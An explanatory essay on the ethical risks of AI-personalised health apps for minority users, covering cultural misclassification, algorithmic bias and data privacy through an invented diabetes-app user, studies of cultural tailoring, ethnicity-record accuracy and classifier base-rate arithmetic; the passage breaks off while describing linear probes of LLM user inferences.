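# Ethical risks of AI-personalised health interventions for minority users: cultural misclassification, algorithmic bias and data privacy

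## What is an AI-personalised health intervention, and what can go wrong?

An AI-personalised health intervention is a service that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to adapt health advice, prompts, coaching or triage (the sorting of patients by urgency) to an individual user. A simple app might move a walking reminder to the hour when the user tends to be free, while a more advanced chatbot might explain a new blood test in light of last year's results. Digital health applications began to appear about two decades ago, and *AI for health behavior change* (Mogles, Joel-Edgar and colleagues, 2025) credits B. J. Fogg with pioneering those that try to change behaviour. The paper does not set a boundary for what counts as AI, because the meaning of the term changes with technology and fashion. The exact boundary matters little here, since simple and advanced programs can fail the same user in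 similar ways.

AI-personalised interventions are appealing for minority users because software can adapt its language, reading level and timing to people whom standard services reach poorly, as *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health* describes in detail. Yet most people who test and use these systems are highly educated and have higher incomes, according to Mogles and colleagues' summary of an article by Hao and colleagues. Who counts as a minority also depends on place. Muslims, for example, are a majority in Lahore but a minority in Detroit.

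### One user, four steps

Nadia, an invented user, is 52, lives near Detroit and has type 2 diabetes and a diabetes-coaching app on her phone. Her family fasts every Ramadan, with no food or drink between dawn and sunset. Nadia does not fast, and she has told only her husband.

The app begins by collecting data. Her glucose meter sends readings, her watch sends steps and sleep, and she types questions into a chat. During Ramadan the watch records that she is awake before dawn, because the household's early meal wakes her, and she asks the app for a lentil soup for eight people, to serve at sunset. She does not mention that she eats lunch. Such omissions are common. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, interviewed physician Jordan Dale, whose patients have brought him an AI tool's diagnosis after forgetting to give the tool their full list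 of medications.

The app uses the signals to build a profile, a stored description that shapes everything it sends later. Some entries are facts that Nadia gave when she signed up: her diabetes, her medicines and a daily step goal. Others are guesses. The app adds that she is fasting because of the early mornings, the sunset recipe and perhaps her surname.

Next it selects or generates advice. It cancels the midday meal reminder, moves her walk to nine in the evening and suggests that she ask her doctor about new times for her tablets. This could be useful to somebody who fasts, but Nadia still eats lunch and gets no help with it.

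Then the app updates the profile from her response. She cooks the soup and gives it a thumbs-up, which the app counts as evidence for the fasting entry. She ignores the evening walks, so the app lowers its estimate of her motivation. Both conclusions are wrong, but the app bases next week's advice on them.

*A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions* (Shah, Buis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same circuit as a closed loop, in which a person's surroundings and habits produce data, an AI agent processes the data, and its output influences what the person does, which produces new data. The paper also identifies a weakness in the stored profile. Many systems keep a running summary of past conversations, which can lose nuance or detail each time it is rewritten. For example, after a couple of rewritings, "cooks for relatives who fast" could become "fasts".

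### Four ways of choosing the advice

The kind of software determines which mistakes are possible. The oldest approach is rule-based tailoring, in which designers write the messages and the conditions for sending them. *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support* (Hietbrink, Middelweerd and colleagues, 2025) tested one such program for two weeks on eight people with type 2 diabetes in the Netherlands. Once or twice a day, each participant got a text message linking to a short questionnaire about their current activity, location, mood, physical or mental restrictions, food cravings and the weather. If-then rules matched the answers to a stock of 215 messages, and the software picked at random among those that fitted. Someone who reported being in a restaurant might get a suggestion of chicken, turkey or salmon with vegetables and potatoes or whole grain rice.

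Participants found the questionnaire easy but felt that it gave only a snapshot, with too little context. It has no questions about religion or fasting. A program like this would therefore never misclassify Nadia as someone who fasts, but it would also miss that her sister does, and might send her sister a message about lunch while she is fasting.

Recommender systems also choose from existing messages, but instead of following a hand-written rule, they predict what a user will respond to from her past behaviour and that of other users. One family of methods, called multi-armed bandits, tries several messages or sending times, tracks which ones people act on, and shifts towards those while still occasionally testing the others. For new users with no relevant data yet, *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* treats a fixed or random sending time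 as a reasonable start. If a system instead relies on other users' records, and few of those users live in a household like Nadia's, its early predictions will suit people whose daily routines differ from hers.

Software can use sensor data to choose a suitable moment to send a prompt. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* describes how wearable sensors help infer when a person is at risk of a change for the worse or receptive to a change for the better. Decision rules then determine what support to give, and designers increasingly use AI to tune them. The review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* covers programs for people with chronic disease. Thirteen of its studies described their design, 11 used data from wearables or other sensors, and four used self-reports.

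The label "just-in-time" is used loosely. Hietbrink and colleagues apply it to their program, although it sent questionnaires on a schedule and relied on participants' answers. In the smoking study used as the example in *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, the software decides every two waking hours whether to suggest an easy coping strategy, a more effortful one or nothing, and participants' own reports of stress can guide the choice. Self-reports matter for Nadia because a questionnaire would let her say that she is at lunch, while a watch detects only that she is sitting still.

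Assistants built on a large language model (LLM) write a new reply each time. An LLM is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers derive these estimates from training data, which consists of texts and other examples. Shah and colleagues illustrate the advantage of LLMs with a message from a user who skipped a walk because of exhaustion. A program that looks for keywords might flag the skipped walk and classify the message as non-adherence. An LLM can connect the exhaustion with the skipped walk, which a coach needs to do to respond sensibly.

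Their own project put an LLM coach, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, into an app for people with systemic sclerosis, a chronic disease that hardens the skin and can damage organs. The later version combines the user's message with instructions about the coach's role, the conversation so far and a stored summary of the user. It can also retrieve passages from a library of approved material, and it screens each reply for diagnoses or dosages before sending it. Such a system can bring up Ramadan without a rule telling it to. This flexibility means it can help Nadia's sister without a special program, but it can also be wrong about Nadia while sounding fluent and considerate.

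Real products mix these approaches. An LLM can write the words while a sensor sets the time and a fixed rule blocks anything dangerous.

### ChatGPT Health

A large current example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI now calls Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI first offered it through a waitlist to a small group of early users and kept it in a separate space from ordinary chats (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 7 January 2026). On 23 July, OpenAI began releasing it to all adults in the United States, on the web and on iPhones. By then, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Among people with early access, more than 70% of health conversations were outside the separate space, so OpenAI stopped requiring it. ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation, within the user's permission settings. *ChatGPT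 Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the Android version on 24 November.

The company's current help page, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, limits the feature to logged-in users in the United States, on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. They can connect:

- Apple Health on an iPhone or Health Connect on an Android phone, which pass on data from watches and fitness apps;
- medical records from supported US providers, which include hospitals on the Epic and Oracle Health record systems, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported;
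- accounts with One Medical, a primary-care company, and Function Health, which sells laboratory tests.

ChatGPT's health feature has all four steps of Nadia's app. Records and sensor readings supply the signals. The profile includes lists of conditions, medications and family history, which users can correct, and ChatGPT can also form "memories" from health conversations. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to sleep better because of an early work schedule, a goal that ChatGPT can then take into account in later chats. A remark about cooking for Ramadan could presumably enter a profile the same way. ChatGPT gives advice in its answers and in proactive updates, for instance when a new record arrives or the sensor data shows a trend. If a user stops taking a drug, she can mention it in conversation and ask ChatGPT to change the list. There is no list for religion, so she would have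 to notice a mistaken belief about hers among the memories or in the replies.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, argue persuasively that such tools perform triage anyway, because people consult them about urgent symptoms despite the disclaimer. They gave the January version 60 written cases under varying conditions and collected 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department.

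The 52% figure is limited because all 64 responses came from four case descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. A further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, produced no such error. OpenAI has also since replaced the version tested. Its *ChatGPT release notes* record the arrival of GPT-6 in ordinary chats in October 2026, with GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users and GPT-6 Sol for Plus and Pro users.

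OpenAI tracks its progress with HealthBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks, scored so that models can be compared). Physicians wrote the scoring criteria. OpenAI reported that by July every GPT-5.6 model was outperforming GPT-5.5 on the version for challenging tasks. An average score alone cannot show whether the model improved for Nadia, because a model can improve for most users without improving for a few.

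### Three harms

**Cultural misclassification** means wrongly treating a user as belonging to a culture or following its norms, or failing to recognise a cultural or linguistic background that matters. It covers three errors with different causes. The software can pick the wrong group, as when it takes an Arab Christian for a Muslim because of a surname. It can pick the right group but make wrong assumptions about the person. Nadia's family is Muslim, for example, but the software guessed wrongly about her own fasting. It can also misread language. If Nadia writes that her mother "had sugar", a common way of referring to diabetes in several languages and dialects, the software may record a sweet snack and miss a family history of the disease.

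The first two errors arise when the app builds the profile. The app misreads language earlier, when it turns messages into signals, and correct information about the user's culture may do nothing to fix this. *AI Triage in Primary Care* describes language-processing models as extremely sensitive to dialect, multilingual input and limited English proficiency (the US term for speaking English less than "very well"), and notes that evaluations rarely account for these.

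**Algorithmic bias** is systematic error or disadvantage that an algorithm produces for one group more than another. The app is biased if, for example, users from Muslim families get bad meal plans more often than other users do. Only a comparison between groups can show this, so one bad meal plan for Nadia does not establish bias. The bias appears when the app selects or generates advice, but it is often caused by choices that developers made before Nadia installed it.

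Training data are one source of bias. *Is it Time to Better Harness Artificial Intelligence for Improving Lifestyle Behaviours?* warns that lifestyle advice based on unrepresentative data may work for the largest part of a population but fail cultural minorities. Another source is the choice of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure, such as a surname for ethnicity. *AI Triage in Primary Care* recounts how algorithms that used health-care costs as a proxy for illness gave Black patients too low a priority, because unequal access to care had distorted the costs. Bias can also grow as the app updates its profiles, because people whom the advice suits keep using the app and supply more data, while others gradually stop.

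It is hard to show that an AI tool is unbiased. Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the patient's race in their test cases and found no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's recommendations, which underrated the urgency in 17.0% of cases with a Black patient and 14.3% with a white one. But their data were compatible with a gap anywhere from about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them, so they fall well short of ruling out racial bias.

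**Exposure of data** can occur even when every entry in the profile is correct. The risk begins when a company collects glucose readings, locations and private messages and stores them on its servers. Building the profile creates more sensitive data, which the user never supplied. According to *AI-Driven Personalized Nutrition*, AI can extract a person's ethnic identity from activity logs or location data that look harmless. The advice can also reveal private information. Suppose the app finally has a correct profile of Nadia, who isn't fasting during Ramadan. A lunch reminder on her lock screen could reveal this to her mother-in-law, who is sitting beside her.

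That possibility complicates the obvious remedy, which is for the app to ask Nadia whether she fasts. Her answer would improve her meal plan, but the company would then hold a fact that she has kept from most of her family.

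## Does tailoring by culture improve health?

Nadia would have been better off with an app that ignored Ramadan, but tailoring by culture can still be useful because advice meant for everyone usually assumes the majority's cooking, daily schedule and family life. Gkiouleka, Harasgama and colleagues (2026), in *Improving behavioural interventions in healthcare to address the needs of disadvantaged groups*, reviewed the evidence for NHS England, which runs England's National Health Service (NHS). They report that disadvantaged groups are less likely to join diet or exercise courses when the times are unsuitable, the language is a barrier or the content is irrelevant to their culture. Such courses can improve average health while widening the gap between groups.

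Cultural tailoring means adapting the content, language or delivery of an intervention to the values and practices of a cultural group. Tailoring can take from an afternoon to several years, depending on how deep the adaptation is.

### Surface and deep tailoring

Surface tailoring changes what users notice at once, such as language, pictures and food examples. Deep tailoring fits the substance of the intervention to a group's values, family roles or beliefs about illness. *Smart Walk*, a smartphone programme that encourages African American women to be more active, does both. Its surface tailoring includes photographs of African American women exercising and weekly videos presented by someone from the local community. Its deep tailoring addresses worries about hair care, since sweat can undo a hairstyle, and the value that many of the women place on caring for others.

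In Nadia's app, the lentil soup would count as surface tailoring, and rescheduling meals and tablets around a fast as deep tailoring. A mistake about the soup would do little harm, but if the app wrongly assumes a fast, a woman with diabetes loses her lunch reminder. Deep tailoring therefore needs stronger evidence that it works, but surface changes may not be enough. *Cultural Adaptations of Healthcare Interventions* cites a synthesis of youth mental health programmes in which surface changes alone did about as well as the control conditions.

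*Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme* (Heim, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) directly compared surface and deep adaptation, using two Albanian versions of a self-help app for depression made for immigrants in Switzerland and Germany. For the surface version, Albanian speakers commented on the text, pictures and exercises. The deep version drew on earlier research in which Albanian-speaking immigrants described suffering as something given by God or fate that a person has to endure. This version used their expressions for distress, explained the treatment in terms of their beliefs about illness, and asked users to set goals that would benefit their family or community.

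Only 18 of the 222 people enrolled in the trial completed the assessment after the programme, and five people in one group and six in the other finished the third of five sessions. Those numbers are far too small to show which version treats depression better. The same programme reduced depression in two earlier trials in Lebanon, where trained helpers contacted participants every week. The Albanian trial offered help only to those who asked for it, and that difference may matter more than the depth of the tailoring.

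### Diabetes education

The best evidence for cultural tailoring comes from diabetes education, where researchers can measure the result with a blood test called HbA1c. The test measures the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it, which reflects a person's average blood glucose over the previous two or three months. Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above.

Gkiouleka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 12 studies with 1,495 participants, in which culturally tailored education helped ethnic minority patients more than standard care did. The effect was largest at six months, when HbA1c had fallen by 0.41. They don't give a unit, but if the figure is in percentage points, the fall would take somebody from 8.5% to about 8.1%. Metformin, a common first drug for type 2 diabetes, typically lowers HbA1c by about one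 point. They also cite a review of 31 studies of diabetes care for African Americans, in which culturally adapted education lowered HbA1c by 0.8 points.

A newer meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Interventions to Improve Glycemic Control*, found something similar among Asian and Pacific Islander adults in the United States. Across nine randomised trials, eight of them with some cultural modification, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.39 points (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.64).

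People, not AI, did this tailoring. *Supported self-management for people with type 2 diabetes*, which summarises earlier reviews, describes programmes that relied on bilingual health professionals, community health workers and peer educators. An app that copies their recipes and vocabulary will not necessarily have the same effect as meeting them. The benefit may also fade. All five meta-analyses in that summary found improvement in the short and medium term, but the long-term results were inconsistent. A small study without a control group, *Effects of culturally-appropriate group education for migrants with type 2 diabetes*, found that participants knew more about diabetes afterwards but had no lasting improvement in blood glucose.

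A bigger problem is that six of the nine trials among Asian and Pacific Islander adults used a waiting list as the control group. Those trials compared a culturally tailored programme with no programme, so they show that the whole package helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the cultural part. An untailored class might have helped too.

### Digital programmes

The results are weaker for digital programmes. *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022) covers 13 randomised trials, with 10,747 participants, of programmes on topics such as smoking, diet and exercise. The adapted programmes did no better than active controls (groups that received some other support). The average difference was 0.10 standard deviations in the short term and 0.20 in the long term, and both estimates were compatible with no effect.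 Physical activity was the exception, with an advantage of 0.48 standard deviations across three trials and 296 people. Balci and colleagues concluded that cultural adaptation could not yet be recommended, given how much work it takes.

We can learn little about the effect of culture from either the failure or the exception, because the control groups did not get unadapted versions of the same programmes. In the three activity trials, one control group got a Fitbit without the rest of the programme, another got text messages and leaflets on other health topics, and the third got a Spanish-language website on other health topics. The 0.48 is therefore the difference between getting an activity programme and not getting one. Nine of the 13 trials also made only surface changes, so the review could hardly test deep tailoring.

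Direct comparisons are rare elsewhere too. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* describes a review of 55 studies of adapted digital programmes for mental disorders. None of the studies compared the adapted version with the original. Heim and colleagues cite one meta-analysis of such comparisons for psychological treatments, which found a medium-sized advantage for the adapted versions but included few studies. For cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring* notes that only a handful of studies found an adapted version more effective than the standard one.

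### What AI adds

If the main objection to cultural tailoring is the work involved, AI could weaken it by reducing that work. Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, tested whether AI can adapt therapy texts as well as a specialist. A Syrian-born psychologist in Sweden and LLMs each translated two Swedish CBT texts into Arabic and adapted them culturally. One text was on facing feared situations and the other on noticing automatic thoughts. The psychologist and the LLMs followed the same instructions, which listed eight things to adapt, including metaphors, goals and social context. The LLMs were also told to act as a licensed psychologist.

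The raters were 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees, including some born in Europe, who lived mostly in Sweden, Denmark and Germany. Each read two texts without knowing their source. They scored the AI versions of the first text about two points higher for cultural relevance on a scale from 5 to 25. This difference disappeared on the second text, and acceptability ratings did not differ significantly between the sources for either text.

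The result is best read as a draw, which is still impressive for the AI. But the experiment compared unnamed models from June 2025 with a single psychologist, and the raters, who were not patients, judged whether a text seemed to fit their culture, not whether it made them less anxious. The AI also saved less time than it might seem, because the psychologist needed only four and a half hours for both texts. The slow part of deep tailoring is finding out what people believe, as Heim and colleagues did before writing their Albanian version, and the AI did not have to do this in the experiment.

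Another approach is to let members of the group supply the preferences. Until a recommender system has data on its users, it can offer only generic suggestions (the "cold start" problem). Sehgal, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Crowdsourcing to Seed and Align an Algorithm*, argue that the generic suggestions African American and Hispanic users receive tend to suit the white majority. To avoid this, they paid 985 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About half identified as Black and half as Hispanic. Each chose three health goals and rated articles from a US government health website for importance and usefulness. The ratings covered 92 articles and took 64 days to collect, at $6.74 per usable respondent.

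This is an easy way to make up for missing data, but it is unclear whether it is a good one, because the paper did not test the recommendations or their effect on health. The respondents had a mean age of 32 and most had attended college, so an older user with less schooling could still start with suggestions meant for someone else. Better ratings also will not help a user if none of the 92 articles deals with her situation. Both groups ranked the same article first, on reducing the risk of stroke.

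### The chatbot that raised referrals

The largest effect on minority users was in a study of a chatbot called Limbic Access. People in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a free service for anxiety and depression, and the chatbot collects their details and symptoms before a clinician assesses them. Habicht and colleagues (2024) studied 129,400 patients, comparing 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar services that used online forms, over the three months before and after the launch.

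The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an independent commentary, sets out the results. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 in the chatbot services and from 30,425 to 32,240 in the others. (The reported increases are 15% and 6%, although the first pair of numbers works out at 17.5%.) The increases were larger for several minority groups:

| Group | Services with the chatbot | Comparison services |
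|---|---|---|
| Asian and Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Nonbinary | +179% | −5% |

These striking numbers may have little to do with culture. Habicht and colleagues credit the chatbot's empathetic replies and customised clinical questions, neither of which is cultural tailoring. In written feedback, people from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than men and women did, while Asian and Black users more often mentioned realising that they needed treatment. The Mental Elf rightly doubts that these comments show why referrals rose, since they averaged only 51 characters. One plausible explanation is that the chatbot made the first step towards treatment less embarrassing, which would be a gain in access.

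A referral also doesn't guarantee treatment. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* examined records from the same national programme, then called IAPT, in four South London boroughs. Most ethnic minority groups were less likely than white British people to get an assessment after referral, and less likely to start treatment after an assessment. More referrals could therefore lead to more treatment, or only to more people dropping out later.

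The main official follow-up was *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology. It allowed the NHS to use Limbic Access and a rival, Wysa, for three years while the companies collect more evidence. About 40% of Talking Therapies services were already using Limbic Access. NICE does not expect the tools to affect patients' outcomes directly, though better information might improve the clinician's assessment.

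In its *Committee discussion*, NICE accepted that the chatbot had increased referrals from under-represented groups. It also noted that most of the evidence came from the companies or from authors affiliated with them, and warned that chatbots may misunderstand people who speak English as an additional language. An earlier observational study, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, reported better recovery rates with Limbic Access, but some of its authors developed and sell the product.

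### Culture or easier access

Researchers count translation as surface tailoring, but it is also the most basic form of access, so the effects of tailoring and access are hard to separate. In the trials among Asian and Pacific Islander adults, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.47 points in studies of people who preferred a language other than English, compared with 0.39 overall. The difference is well within the margin of error. Even if it were real, it could simply mean that patients benefit from advice they can understand.

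A trial could isolate the effect of cultural content by giving everybody the same app in their preferred language, adding the cultural content for a random half, and measuring HbA1c a year later. Developers rarely check their tailoring that carefully. *Tailoring in eHealth lifestyle interventions targeting people with cardiometabolic conditions* (Van Mellaert, Kreuzberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 digital programmes for people with low incomes, little education or insecure work, excluding those that tailored only to culture. Of the 27 programmes, 26 used fixed rules for tailoring, and nobody had evaluated the tailoring in 15 of the 27. Evidence that a digital programme works therefore seldom shows whether its tailoring helps, and even less often whether tailoring by AI does.

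### Who is missing from the trials

Any average effect applies best to the people researchers studied. In *Invisible Users in Digital Health*, Ke, Pai and colleagues (2026) found 18 studies of digital exercise programmes for women from immigrant and minority-language backgrounds in English-speaking countries. Fourteen concerned Latina women, and the others concerned Korean American, Chinese American or several groups of Asian women. None focused on Somali or Arab women, so designers would have found no direct evidence there on how to help them.

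Other people join the trials but do not use the software. *Weight management interventions for pregnant women from minority ethnic populations*, a review of British studies, describes a trial in which 75% of white European women registered for the app, compared with 48% of women from ethnic minorities. The gap was narrower for group classes, at 89% and 71%. None of the three studies in the review reported whether women from ethnic minorities dropped out more often. If they did, the final results would mostly come from women the programme already suited.

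Sehgal and colleagues' respondents stated their own ethnicity, and Heim and colleagues' participants chose to sign up for a programme in Albanian. Nadia lacked this advantage because her app had to infer her background.

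## How does a system assign a user to the wrong culture?

Nadia's app labelled her based on a soup recipe, some early mornings and perhaps her surname. Other systems start from an ethnicity code in a medical record, or from a name and an address. Any of these can produce a wrong label, and the measured errors are most common among small groups and people of mixed heritage.

### Labels in health records

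A system can assign a user to the wrong culture by relying on medical records, which often list a race or ethnicity that nobody asked the patient about. Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* that staff in England sometimes fill in a patient's ethnicity by assumption, and that later records copy it. McAdam, Richard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* that the US military's enrolment system may copy a service member's race into the blank record of a spouse or child.

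Razieh and colleagues compared four sets of NHS records, the largest covering 47.8 million people, with the same people's answers in the 2021 census. At least 96% of patients recorded as White British had described themselves that way in the census, compared with at most 75% for the mixed categories and at most 6% for Gypsy or Irish Traveller. If a health programme for Travellers used these records to find its users, at least 94% of the people it contacted would have given a different ethnicity in the census.

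Some patients could not get a correct label because the form had no box for them. The hospital records and those of Talking Therapies, the service where a chatbot increased referrals, had no category for Arab or Traveller patients. None of the four sets of records had one for Roma patients.

Merging categories makes the labels more accurate. When Razieh and colleagues reduced 18 ethnic categories to five, overall agreement with the census rose from 86–92% to 93–96%. But a merged label such as "Asian" is less useful to a diet app, because it covers both Pakistani Muslims and Indian Hindus, who may eat differently and fast at different times. In *Addressing Racial and Ethnic Inequity in Data-driven Health Technologies*, O'Brien, Van Dael and colleagues similarly object that the British label "BAME" (Black, Asian and Minority Ethnic) hides large differences between groups and leaves out white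 minorities such as Travellers.

### Indigenous and mixed-heritage patients

Sensitivity and positive predictive value measure how well records identify a group. Sensitivity is the share of the group's members whom the records label correctly, and positive predictive value is the share of people with the label who are members. McAdam and colleagues calculated both for 5,294 serving and retired members of the US military by comparing their records with a questionnaire. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* reports both measures for mothers in Florida. Amele, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Quality of ethnicity data within Scottish health records*, compared the records of 3.8 million people with the 2011 census.

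| Records | Group | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | White | 93% | 96% |
| US military | American Indian or Alaska Native | 62% | 57% |
| Florida hospitals | White | 90.7% | 89.6% |
| Florida hospitals | American Indian or Alaska Native | 28.2% | 25.2% |
| Scotland | White Scottish | 64.9% | 96.1% |
| Scotland | Mixed or multiple ethnicity | 33.2% | 30.0% |
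| Scotland | Gypsy/Traveller | 3.9% | 28.3% |

The Scottish sensitivities are low even for the majority because 30% of people had no ethnicity on record. Florida hospitals recorded 30.3% of Native American mothers as Asian or Pacific Islander, slightly more than they recorded correctly.

A system may assign a user to the wrong culture because "Indian" can mean either Native American or from India. In *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2025) found 1,271 people in a Minnesota county with at least one record describing them as Native American. After checking notes, birth certificates and relatives' records, they concluded that 225 of these people (17.7%) were not Native American. Of those 225, 200 had needed interpreters, mostly for languages of the Indian subcontinent and Southeast Asia.

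These mistakes distort what a system learns about the group. Depending on the year, 39% to 47% of correctly identified Native Americans smoked, compared with 8% to 23% of people wrongly recorded as Native American. Software trained on the unchecked records would underestimate smoking among Native Americans and might offer them less help to quit.

Many databases store only one race per person, which is a problem for people of mixed heritage. McAdam and colleagues found that military records listed 51.3% of people who had described themselves as both white and Native American as white, and 12.2% as Native American. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* reports that an American children's emergency department had errors in its records for 56 of 206 children, including all 17 whose parents described them as multiracial. The records were wrong for 23 of the 29 children whose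 race or ethnicity differed from the parent's.

McLeod and Harris (2023) report in *Action plan for achieving high quality ethnicity data* that New Zealand's national health index misses 21% of Māori, and 30% of Māori aged 20 to 24. They warn that algorithms trained on such data will inherit the error, which will affect the treatment recommended to Māori and the care they can get.

There is good evidence that the undercount of Māori has more to do with how clinic staff collect ethnicity data than with patients choosing not to identify themselves. *Towards Effective Māori Health Monitoring* (McLeod, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) rejects the explanation that patients are reluctant, citing audits in which staff asked patients again in the same setting, this time following the official protocol. The audits consistently found many more Māori than the existing records had. However, a properly worded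 question might also make some patients more willing to answer.

Wrong labels can also hide a group's need for help. Using census labels, Amele and colleagues found that Scottish Gypsy/Travellers had 1.68 times the White Scottish group's risk of hospitalisation or death from COVID-19 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.74). With labels from health records, the estimate fell to 0.73 (0.10 to 5.15). The health records had correctly labelled only about 100 of the 2,644 Gypsy/Travellers in the study, far too few to detect the risk.

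### Guessing from names and addresses

Where a record has no ethnicity, a developer can estimate it. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a common American method, starts from census tables showing what share of people with each surname belong to each group. It then adjusts for where the person lives:

Probability of group, given name and area ∝ (share of people with that name who are in the group) × (share of the group who live in that area)

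Suppose half of the people with a certain surname belong to a group, and members of the group are four times as likely as other people to live in the user's neighbourhood. Taking the neighbourhood into account raises the odds of membership from 1:1 to 4:1, so the estimated probability is 80%. If the system labels everyone above 50% as a member, it will mislabel one in five people with that surname in that neighbourhood.

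The method will also miss group members who have moved to a part of town where few others live. A surname may not match the family's culture after adoption or marriage. If a woman takes her husband's surname, for example, the software assigns her to his group. The method is therefore least reliable for people whose lives cross group boundaries, who are often misclassified in the records too.

This method could not have helped Nadia's app much. The US census does not ask about religion, so the tables have no entry for Muslims. A developer could compile a list of names common among Muslims, but many Christians from the Middle East share those names, and the list could not be used to tell who fasts.

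An estimate like this can still be useful for statistics. If 1,000 people each have an 80% chance of belonging to a group, a researcher can expect about 800 members without knowing who they are. But a health app sends advice to one person at a time, so it has to identify which users are members.

### Why most labels can be wrong

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the people it labels as members of a group if that group is small. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, 2% of whom belong to a minority. Its classifier correctly labels 90% of members (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 97% of non-members unlabelled (its specificity). It would then label 180 members and 294 non-members as belonging to the minority, so about 62% of those labels would be wrong.

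- The group has 200 members. The classifier labels 90% of them, or 180 people, and misses 20.
- The other 9,800 users are not members. The classifier wrongly labels 3% of them, or 294 people.
- It therefore labels 474 people as members, of whom 180 really are. 180 ÷ 474 = 0.38.

Only about 38% of the people with the label belong to the group. Yet the classifier is right about 9,686 of the 10,000 users, so its developer could honestly advertise 97% accuracy. In general:

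Positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Finding more of the members barely helps. Even with perfect sensitivity, only 200 of 494 labels (40%) would be right. Reducing false alarms helps much more. At 99% specificity, the classifier would wrongly label 98 people instead of 294, and 65% of its labels would be right. If 30% of users were members, 93% of the original classifier's labels would be right, so a test in a neighbourhood with many members reveals little about how the app will perform nationwide.

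A small difference in specificity can greatly change how often a recorded ethnic label is correct. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison of American health records with patients' own descriptions. The records had a sensitivity of 70.9% and a specificity of 98.8% for Black patients, and 83.8% and 99.8% for Hispanic patients. In a clinic where each group made up 2% of patients, about 55% of the "Black" labels and about 90% of the "Hispanic" labels would be correct, mostly because specificity is one percentage point higher for Hispanic patients.

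The same arithmetic helps explain the poor figure for English Travellers, who make up about 0.1% of the population. If staff mistakenly record even a tiny fraction of the 38.5 million White British people as Travellers, the wrong entries can easily outnumber the real Travellers.

Whether 38% is good enough depends on what the app does with the label. An unwanted soup recipe is harmless, but cancelling the midday meal reminder might suit 180 people while depriving 294 others of it. The app should ask the user before cancelling the reminder.

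### Cues in the conversation

An LLM can infer who a user is from the conversation, without a medical record or surname, and adapt its answers even if the user hasn't asked it to. Researchers call this implicit personalisation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tests how stereotypes affect these inferences.

The researchers built 14,000 simulated conversations from templates. In each one, the user says hello and then asks for advice six times, about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations cover only neutral topics, such as bread or watching movies, while others cover only topics stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men. They collected 404 such items, most of them from 141 social science articles.

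Some users stated their age, gender, race or income in their greetings, and others gave no information. In another set of conversations, users stated one identity and then discussed topics associated with another, such as a man asking about clothing design. The study covered 13 groups.

The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone can download them and examine their internal workings, which outsiders cannot do with most commercial chatbots.

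### Reading the model's internal representation

Each layer of an LLM turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can predict the user's group from this list. For each group, the probe multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the group with the highest total.

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on greetings for which they knew the right answer, including some that gave no information. They then inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" at several points in each conversation and applied the probe to the numbers the model produced.

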